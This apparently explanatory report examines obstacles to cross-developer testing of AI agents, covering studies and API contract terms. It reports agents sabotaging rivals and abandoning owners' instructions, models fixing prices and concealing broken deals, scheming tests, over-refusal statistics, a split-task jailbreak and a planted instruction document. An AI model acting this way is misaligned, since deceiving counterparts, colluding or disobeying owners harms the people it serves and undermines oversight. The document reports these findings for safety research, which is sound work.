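# Practical obstacles to testing one developer's AI agents against rival developers' agents

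## What is a cross-developer test, and why is it harder than testing one model?

In a cross-developer test, AI agents that run on different companies' models interact while a tester records the result. The agents might bargain over a price, edit the same codebase or compete for slots in a shared booking system. In most safety testing, a tester gives tasks to a single model and scores what it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, said that AI systems "are developed and tested in isolation" even though they would soon be dealing with one another.

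Most groups of agents in use today have a single owner, but different owners' agents have begun to interact on shared digital infrastructure, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals issued jointly with Google DeepMind and other funders. Purchasing is a likely setting for these interactions. Walmart already uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). A supplier could negotiate through its own agent too.

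### The parts of an agent, and what an outsider can reach

A manufacturer that needs 500 valves might hand the purchase to an AI agent. The core of the agent is a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply, which the manufacturer rents from developer A. The model cannot buy anything on its own, so the manufacturer adds a system prompt and tools. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, such as the highest acceptable price and when to walk away. The tools might include a supplier catalogue, an email account and a way to place orders. The manufacturer also needs a scaffold, the software that stores what has happened so far, passes the model's requests to the tools and calls the model again until the job is finished. The agent is the model, system prompt, tools and scaffold acting together over many steps. The valve supplier it negotiates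 with uses a selling agent that runs on a model from developer B.

People in the field use these words loosely, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out, and "harness" often means the same thing as "scaffold". Whichever word is used, testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A result for B's model in one scaffold may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

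An episode is one complete run of an interaction, from the first message to the outcome. The outcome is what has changed in the world by the end, which can differ from what the agents wrote. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. In the valve example, the outcome is the quantity and price in the order on file. A model's output varies from run to run, so one episode is weak evidence, and testers repeat each set-up many times.

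Outsiders normally reach a model through an API, a paid programming interface that accepts requests and returns the model's replies. The API gives a tester developer B's model but not the supplier's selling agent, so the tester has to write a system prompt, build a scaffold and supply tools, and these will differ from the supplier's. Liang and Xu worked this way with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They left out the approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off that surround a real purchasing system because they wanted to measure how the models themselves bargain. The choice is sound for that purpose, but a real company's controls might have blocked a bad contract that appears in their data.

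Alternatively, the tester can bargain with the supplier's actual agent, as a customer would. This tests the whole system, but the tester cannot read the agent's system prompt, may not know which model it runs on, and cannot reset it to the same state before each episode.

### Three tests of a buyer and a seller

In a side-by-side comparison, the tester gives A's model and B's model the same task separately. Each might buy 500 valves from the same scripted seller, and the tester compares the prices to see which model got the better deal. The two models never exchange a message, so the comparison doesn't show how they treat each other.

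A pairing is two agents that a tester runs together. In a self-pairing, both are copies of the same agent, as when developer A's agent buys from another copy of itself. The two agents interact, so the tester can see whether they reach a deal, repeat themselves without making progress, or agree to something neither owner would want. Developer A can run this test without asking anyone, but the test is limited because both agents tend to behave the same way.

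In a cross-developer test, A's agent buys from B's agent. Only this test shows what the valve manufacturer and its supplier would face. The outcome also depends on which agent buys and which sells, so a thorough tester also has B's agent buy from A's. Liang and Xu found that swapping buyer and seller between two providers' models shifted the split of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points.

A cross-developer test alone cannot show why a negotiation failed. If developer A's buyer and developer B's seller fail to agree, the fault may lie in A's agent, in B's agent or in the combination. To tell these apart, the tester also needs to pair A's buyer with A's seller and B's buyer with B's seller as a baseline, which already turns one experiment into three.

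### Why two good self-pairings do not settle the mixed case

Suppose each offer for the valves has a field marked "payment". Agents from developer A always put the total there, so 500 valves at $20 each appear as 10,000. Agents from developer B always put the price per valve, so the same offer appears as 20. Either convention works if both sides use it. The table lists the buyer's payoff first. A payoff of 1 means that the party gets a valid contract, and 0 means that the deal fails because the two sides interpret the field differently.

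| | Seller from A (writes the total) | Seller from B (writes the unit price) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer from A (reads it as the total) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer from B (reads it as the unit price) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A tester who runs only self-pairings fills in the top-left and bottom-right cells and finds two perfect scores. Those scores don't constrain the other two cells. If the agents asked whenever a figure looked odd, the zeros would become ones, but the self-pairing scores would stay the same. The mix-up does happen, though rarely. Among thousands of negotiations, Liang and Xu found four contracts in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had put a unit price where the total belonged.

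This problem does not arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. In these games, a player can in principle find a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so a developer can perfect it in private. Hammond and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears once the players share some interests. There may then be many good but incompatible solutions, such as driving on the left and driving on the right.

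The researchers tested a version of that example. They gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which in the experiment meant pulling to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The results show that two drivers can block an ambulance even when each follows a rule that works on its own. They don't measure how often commercial agents clash, because the researchers created the conflict deliberately and both models came from one developer.

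Pairing a model with itself can also mislead in a subtler way, even when every deal closes. Liang and Xu measured how buyer and seller divided the surplus, the joint gain from trading rather than walking away. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bought from a copy of itself, the buyer took 91.4%. It took only 61.2% when buying from Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and 21.0% when selling to it. Much of the 91.4% came from Qwen3-Max being a weak seller, which a tester couldn't have learned from the self-pairing alone because the same model played both sides. All 1,440 negotiations between the three providers' leading models ended in agreement, so a tester who counted only completed deals would have missed the effect.

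Games of deception produce larger gaps. In Werewolf, a hidden minority of "werewolves" tries to outlast the other players without being found out. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, playing as the werewolves, won 89% of games against other models and 37% against itself. Part of the difference is that its own copies are harder to fool than the average opponent. A developer who saw only the 37% would still underestimate how well the model deceives other developers' models.

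Another case comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had open models play it for 50 rounds. Three larger models cooperated with their own copies every time. Their cooperation collapsed when they were paired with the small Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects. A tester who ran only the self-pairings could not have learned whether the larger models would retaliate or go on cooperating and lose. The effect is limited, since the perfect cooperation vanished once the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

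Several results suggest that self-pairings overstate how well a model will do with models from other families. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models from one family are much better at choosing matching answers without communicating. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports higher deal rates within model families than across them, with GPT-4o-mini as the exception. But the pattern is not universal. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with its own copies in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own. Teams mixing the two scored in between, about what one would guess. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) likewise reports no loss when separately trained driving agents met,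 although one team had trained them all by the same method. Mixed results are therefore sometimes predictable, but nobody can tell when without running some mixed tests.

### Safe alone, harmful together

The same gap affects safety. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents can produce disastrous results together even when each faithfully serves its owner, and that judging each model separately can miss dangers that arise from the combination. Their most concrete evidence is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which an attacker split a harmful task into pieces. The difficult but innocent-looking pieces went to Anthropic's strong, cautious Claude 3 Opus, and the openly harmful pieces went to Meta's weaker Llama 2 70B, whose safeguards the researchers had broken. On a task that involved writing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the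 two together succeeded 43% of the time.

The experiment differs from two honest agents negotiating over valves, because a human planned that division of labour and one of the models was no longer safe in any ordinary sense. It does establish that a pair of models can fail even when each passes on its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues make the same point about agents inside one organisation in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025): "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They assume that the organisation controls how every agent is set up, and leave separately governed agents, which would include the manufacturer's and the supplier's, to future work.

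A cross-developer test is harder to run than a test of one model because half of the experiment is another company's product. When a tester examines a single model, everything else in the experiment is the tester's own work and stays fixed.

### Who could run one

Developer A can inspect its own model completely, including the internal numbers that produce each answer. It can usually access developer B's model only as an API customer, and it is also B's competitor. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to coordinate their safety tests because their agents could interact in the real world, but they expect concerns about commercial secrets to hinder this.

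Academics usually have API access to both models but no privileged access to either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that when researchers have only the commercial version, the provider's guardrails can hide what a model is capable of, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for firm statistics. Open models, which anyone can download and run, avoid both problems, though the best of them trail the leading commercial ones.

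Commercial evaluators sometimes get access to a model before its release, by arrangement with its developer. Usually they can send requests and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, but cannot inspect the model's internals. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally pass know-how from one to another, a risk that any cross-developer tester with deep access would have to manage.

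Government institutes may have the best access. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reported that the center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now has agreements with five rival developers.

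That access depends on politics. The White House wanted a US review before the British institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes staff at the American centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence.

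Whoever the tester is, five obstacles stand in the way:

- Contract terms may forbid a company to use a rival's model for some kinds of testing.
- A developer can change or replace the model behind an API without telling the tester.
- The other agent's system prompt is usually hidden.
- Possible pairings multiply with every new model, prompt and scaffold.
- Rate limits cap the number of requests, and every episode costs money on both sides.

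## Which cross-developer tests have been run so far?

Few published tests have put rival developers' agents together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but one model at a time. In 2026 Anthropic ran dozens of agents in a shared environment, but all of them used its own Claude models. Academics and Andon Labs, a small AI safety testing company, ran most of the tests that did mix rival developers' agents, and they usually assembled the agents themselves.

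### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In early summer 2025, OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August, in parallel with Anthropic. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interrupted the tests. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API and in most tests let them reason before answering.

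This was a side-by-side comparison, and neither company set a Claude agent to bargain or work with an OpenAI agent. The comparison was also loose. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company has different access to the models and knows its own better.

The part of the exercise closest to everyday agent work was a set of 13 environments that OpenAI had designed with Apollo Research. Each gives an agent a reason to break a rule and then lie about it. In one, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then discovers that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each model 100 times in every environment, for a total of 1,300 runs per model. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 with reasoning on and o4-mini schemed more. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models,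 although it had developed the environments to catch its own small reasoning models, which should, if anything, have made Claude look better.

The models differed more on factual questions without web access. The Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often but made more things up. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. The Claude models were the best at following a system prompt when a user tried to override it, and they matched o3's perfect score on one test of keeping a password secret.

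*OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini the most willing to help with requests related to terrorism or bioweapons, while Claude and o3 resisted more often. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic also found that Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to go along with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations. A model that gives way to a persistent user might also give way to a persistent negotiating partner, but finding out would require a test that includes such a partner.

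OpenAI described the tests as "overall straightforward to run", but the problems that came up would also arise in a test where the agents actually interacted.

Anthropic left out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3 and one of OpenAI's strongest models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying it did so because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports."

OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a layer of instructions in addition to the system prompt, but Claude models have no equivalent. In one test, the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. OpenAI excluded those scores and compared all the models using only the system prompt. This comparison is fairer, but OpenAI's models ran without a protection that a real deployment could use.

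Grading was also a problem. In a jailbreak test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways, and an automatic grader scored the replies. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reviewed the errors by hand and concluded that grading mistakes caused most of the gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could discreetly turn away old and disabled tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which is arguably the better reply, but the grader marked it as a failure. The grader made mistakes with every model, but more with the Claude models. In a test where two developers' agents talk to each other, a similar mistake could lead testers to blame the wrong agent.

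For the exercise's tests of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took human testers' conversations with particular models and replayed the user's side, word for word, to the other models. This shortcut would not work for a negotiation between agents, because each message responds to the last one, so both agents have to run live every time.

OpenAI concluded that shared scaffolding and common standards would make future rounds easier, and said the American and British government institutes were well placed to help. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated work to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", as Crouse reports.

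### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claudes

On 13 August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of experiments with agents that share codebases, markets and servers. All the models named in the paper are Claude models. The paper starts from the expectation that agents will soon interact much more often in the real world.

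In one experiment on a shared codebase, the researchers started three copies of the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and told each to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. At first, none had any indication that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to treat each other as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that killed competing processes in a loop, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

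The outcome depended heavily on the model. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each one. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest in which the best-performing language would win the codebase. The losers then dropped their owners' instructions and conceded. In one of these episodes, the agent working in the language Rust had reasoned privately about which measures would look neutral but still favour Rust.

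The 98% score comes from testing three copies of Mythos 5 together. A truce needs every party to stop, and all three copies lean towards compromise. Mythos 5 might fail to get a truce with a rival developer's agent that keeps fighting, or it might stand down first and lose its owner's work. The experiment can't show which would happen, and the older Claude models' results suggest that an uncooperative opponent is plausible.

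Anthropic also tested pricing in a Bertrand game, where several sellers offer the same product and compete on price alone. Between three and eight agents played, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

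Anthropic attributes much of this to similarity between agents. Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, so when one makes a bad decision, the others tend to make it too. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a computer game, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

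Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and "presumably, won't all be Claudes". It says nothing else about rival models and doesn't explain why it left them out. A group of identical agents is probably close to the worst case for the flooded queue, but may be close to the best case for the truces.

Other experiments dealt with how agents share work and information. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents that worked alone, but it used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the code that both covered, they found about as many flaws per unit of computation. In the game-building experiment, groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced hundreds of code changes that nobody merged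 into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by avoiding each other's files.

Pooling facts was also hard. The researchers split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents so that only the facts each held privately pointed to the right answer. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

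One existing design would be easy to adapt for a cross-developer test. A listening agent chose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy at higher lying rates, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Replacing the lying script with another developer's agent would show whether a Claude model can detect a liar that adapts to it. The other three scripts and most of the scoring could stay the same.

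### Two developers in one laboratory

The academic study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on two developers' models but put them on separate servers on the chat platform Discord. The study invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one server. The other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared the second server. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that members of the public also run, and each had an email account, lasting memory and a virtual computer.

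The exchanges between named agents all involved agents running on the same model, Kimi. Two of them, told to answer each other's messages, continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text. A researcher also tricked one Kimi agent into storing a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit. The document contained instructions to get other agents to shut down on an invented holiday, and the agent complied by sending a manipulative email to another agent. It also shared the document with a third agent without being prompted.

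The two Claude agents treated each other better. When a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The one that refused later read the other's summary of its day and warned it that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy. They ran on the same model but initially responded differently, which shows how little one episode proves. The exchange also leaves open whether a Claude agent would heed the same warning from a Kimi agent, or the other way round.

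Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. Their approach suits a search for unknown problems, but it provides no failure rates or separate results for each pairing of agents.

The study's practical problems matter more here. One of the Kimi agents repeatedly broke off mid-answer with "An unknown error occurred" when a researcher asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The researchers traced the interruptions to Moonshot's API. In a negotiation, the other side would only see the agent stop replying, and a tester who kept no error logs might record that as a refusal or a bargaining tactic. Scheduled tasks also failed often, and the team upgraded OpenClaw during the study. Such a change is acceptable in case studies, but in a measured comparison it would mean that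 the early and late episodes tested different agents.

### Rival sellers in one market

Rival developers' models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which each model runs a vending machine business. In the summer 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they could email each other under pseudonyms, so a sender's name did not reveal the model.

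All three sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and it then cut its own price to $2.14. At the agreed price, each seller made 65 cents a bottle. By giving up one cent of that, GPT-5.6 Sol might take customers from both competitors, which is why such agreements are fragile.

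Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

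In one earlier round, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the website Claude World. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in another round, Claude Fable 5 faced Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one to initiate price collusion. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. This explains only part of the difference, because a larger share of Fable 5's emails were also about coordination.

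In these rounds, models from three different companies also fixed prices, a result Anthropic's pricing game could not have shown. Similarity between agents may make collusion easier, but mixing developers does not prevent it. It is harder to say whether mixing makes the agreements less stable. Agents broke promises in the Arena, but the Arena differs from the Bertrand game in almost everything else too, from the length of the game to the goods on sale. To isolate the effect of mixing, Andon Labs would need to rerun the Arena on the same street with three copies of Opus 5 and count the broken agreements again.

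The Opus 5 result also contrasts with Anthropic's own testing. Five days earlier, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, since Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs used a market with competitors. A model might also behave worse because it recognises a simulation, though Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. The concern seems reasonable, but if models can't tell the difference, the audit and the Arena are equally good guides to real conduct despite their conflicting results.

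The Arena's main weakness as a cross-developer test is that all the sellers compete at once. Opus 5's eleven broken agreements are a total for that group of sellers, which does not separate its conduct towards Kimi K3 from its conduct towards GPT-5.6 Sol. Its treatment of each rival might also have depended on which other seller was present. New models join each round, so a change in results between rounds could come from the new model, its opponents or chance.

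### How close the tests come to real encounters

Unlike the Arena, Liang and Xu's negotiation study reported its results pair by pair, though with bare models.

| Study | Models | Did rivals' agents interact? | Results by pairing? | What the testers ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Two Claude, four OpenAI | No | No pairings | Models through an API, some safeguards relaxed |
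| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude only | No | Same-model groups only | Claude Code in the codebase conflict |
| Shapira and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not in the named exchanges | No | Agents in a public scaffold |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Three or four per round, from two or three developers | Yes | Figures per model | Models running a simulated business |
| Liang and Xu | Nine, from three developers | Yes | Yes | Bare models with the testers' prompts |

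The smaller game studies described earlier belong with Liang and Xu's.

The basic experiment is therefore feasible. A small company can run three developers' leading models in one market for a simulated year, enough times to report averages. Academics can test fixed pairs of models, with each model in both roles. Public test environments are also available. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market in which customers' agents and businesses' agents search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. It was built to be extended, so a team could add its own agents and data without having to write the market first.

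None of these studies tested one company's finished agent against another's with each owner's real instructions, tools and approval rules in place. Claude Code in Anthropic's codebase conflict came closest to a finished product, but it only ran alongside other copies of itself. None of the studies measured sabotage or broken agreements for each pair of models, with same-model runs of the same task as a baseline. A natural first test would be to repeat Anthropic's codebase conflict with a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini agent, each working in its own developer's coding product.

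## Do API terms allow a company to test a rival's agents?

A tester must accept three companies' contracts before running a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini agent in one codebase. An academic who runs such a test and publishes the results is fairly safe, but a developer that trains a competing model on the transcripts is in breach. It is unclear whether a developer may test how its unreleased agent behaves with a rival's agent.

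### What the contracts forbid

AI developers' terms commonly include a no-compete clause, which bars customers from using a model or its output to build rival products or models. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the contract for businesses that use its API, gives customers ownership of the output but forbids them from using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It also forbids reverse engineering, bypassing safety measures and evading usage limits.

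A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. It probably keeps the restrictions, because OpenAI's edition for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, repeats them word for word. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main agreement where the two conflict, add no general no-compete clause.

OpenAI allows two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune the models OpenAI offers for fine-tuning, and they may use output to develop models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't share those models. A tester could therefore train a private classifier to find price-fixing in thousands of transcripts. Sharing it with other testers would fall outside the exception, though the tester could still argue that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI.

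The ban on reverse engineering covers attempts to copy a model through its answers or to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's systems. A test in which agents haggle over valves does neither. The ban might cover a test in which one agent tries to make the other reveal its system prompt, depending on who wrote the prompt. One that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT is arguably part of OpenAI's systems, but one that the valve supplier wrote is not.

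OpenAI also forbids customers from transferring API keys, the codes that identify an account. So the supplier cannot lend its key to a tester who wants to run the selling agent exactly as the supplier does.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or support anyone else's attempt to do any of these things. Under a later clause, "including" does not limit what comes before it, so training a competing model is only one example of building a competing product.

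Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) already had nearly the same wording. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* shows that the version in effect in October 2026 dates from June 2025.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to develop competing models, and from trying to reverse engineer, extract or replicate its components. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists both bans in the 2026 version. Google's wording falls between the other two companies' in scope, because it applies whether or not the customer keeps the output, but only when the customer is developing models.

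xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses had the broadest wording. In June 2025 they barred customers from using a service to "help develop" anything similar to or competitive with it, unless xAI approved this in the order form. The business terms for xAI's Grok models now appear as SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*.

### Restricting output and restricting purpose

Suppose developer A builds a buying agent on its own unreleased model and has it negotiate 1,000 valve contracts with a selling agent that runs on developer B's model. The buying agent concedes too early. A's engineers rewrite the buying agent's system prompt and delete the transcripts.

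If B's contract restricts the use of output, A has a good defence, because none of B's text went into A's model. A read the text, learned something about its own agent and deleted it. Deleting the transcripts does not help if the contract restricts the purpose of access, because A was using B's model to prepare a product that competes with B's.

The two kinds of clause also cover different companies. OpenAI's clause applies to competing AI models, so it probably doesn't cover a software firm that builds a purchasing agent on someone else's model. Because Anthropic's clause applies to products and services, the same firm could be a competitor if Anthropic sells something similar, even if the firm has never trained a model. The manufacturer that only wants to buy valves competes with neither company, so neither clause restricts its testing.

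A developer might prefer to restrict the purpose of API use because it usually knows who its rivals are, whereas proving that a rival's model learned from particular transcripts is difficult. But such a restriction is hard to apply when one organisation has several purposes. A large developer's safety team and product team may send almost identical requests, and the results of a safety test can improve a product.

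### Four tests under the two contracts

The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms to four tests. It assumes that nobody has special permission.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An academic pairs two developers' models and publishes the results | Clearly allowed, unless the test bypasses safeguards | Clearly allowed in ordinary cases |
| A developer tests its unreleased agent against the rival's model | Disputed | Disputed, with a greater risk of breach |
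| That developer trains a competing model on the transcripts | Clearly forbidden | Clearly forbidden |
| A neutral operator passes the transcripts to all participants | Disputed | Disputed, and a breach if the operator knowingly helps someone train a rival |

The academic is not building a competitor and owns the output. Both companies also treat a customer's prompts and outputs as the customer's own confidential information, so the academic is free to release them. OpenAI's agreement bars each party from putting the other's name in its "media" without written permission, which, read literally, might cover a paper that names GPT-5. However, OpenAI welcomes research on its API in a separate publication policy, and academics regularly publish such papers. The main limit is the ban on bypassing safety measures. A study of how two agents split a surplus does not violate this ban, but one that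 has an agent jailbreak an OpenAI model could break the contract even if the purpose is to make the model safer.

A developer could argue that the terms allow it to test an unreleased agent against a rival's. Both of OpenAI's exceptions concern training, which suggests that "use Output to develop" means feeding the output into a model. But OpenAI wrote "develop" rather than "train", and evaluation is a normal part of developing anything. Anthropic uses the word "build". Measuring a product is different from building it, but engineers build agents by repeatedly testing them and fixing what went wrong.

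A reasonable reading of the terms would depend on how the results are used. If developer A runs one round of negotiations against developer B's model before release and reports the failures in a safety document, that is hard to describe as using B's model to build a competitor. If A runs the same negotiations every night and uses the scores to choose the next day's training, B's model has become part of how A trains its own. Most real testing falls between these two cases, and the contracts do not define the line between permitted and prohibited use.

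The terms forbid A from training on the transcripts even if A removes B's messages from the text its model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. A buying agent that practises against B's seller learns from B's replies, although it never copies them. This counts as using output to develop a model under OpenAI's terms, and as access to build a competing product under Anthropic's.

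The neutral operator has a different problem. To understand why a negotiation failed, A and B each need to read what the other's agent wrote. Each therefore receives its competitor's output, thousands of examples at a time.

OpenAI's agreement defines output as what the service returns to a customer's own input, and adds that responses generated for other users are not that customer's output. A participant who trains on transcripts from the operator may therefore not be breaking its own contract with OpenAI, and the operator hasn't trained anything. But if participants log in to a testbed that the operator has built on OpenAI's API, they count as its end users, and the operator is not allowed to let them train competing models. So whether the operator is in breach could depend on whether it sends participants the transcripts or hosts the testbed for them.

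Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party closes much of that gap. An operator who shares transcripts knowing that a participant will train on them is helping to build a competitor. If the operator requires every participant to sign a promise not to train on them, sharing them looks much more like supporting safety research. A more cautious operator could keep the transcripts on its own servers, let participants read them there and release only scores. Academics who post full transcripts online can't control who trains on them, since any developer can download them.

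### Finished agents have further terms

These contracts cover models reached through an API, but not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which many people use and which run with their developers' own instructions and tools. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, forbid automatically extracting output. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access by bots or scripts unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly permitted it. xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers also ban bots.

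An agent is an automated user, so connecting one to a consumer app is close to what these terms prohibit. A person could copy messages between the two by hand for ten episodes, but this would be impractical for a thousand. OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid presenting output as human-written, which rules out a test where ChatGPT's counterpart believes its messages come from a person. Coding products are easier to test because Claude Code and its competitors can run with an API key.

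Agents from smaller companies also come with their own terms. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, and its *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the product or its output to develop competing products or train any AI model, unless Cognition agrees in writing. A tester who pairs Devin with another company's agent has to comply with both companies' terms.

Some terms also bind the company that receives an AI system's requests. ChatGPT can send requests to outside apps, such as a restaurant's booking service, and OpenAI's *Plugin terms* bar the app's maker from using those requests to develop competing models. If the app were another developer's agent, that developer would need to keep these requests out of its training data.

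Buying the model elsewhere does not avoid the restrictions. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service Bedrock, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's clause on competing products word for word.

### Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI in August 2025

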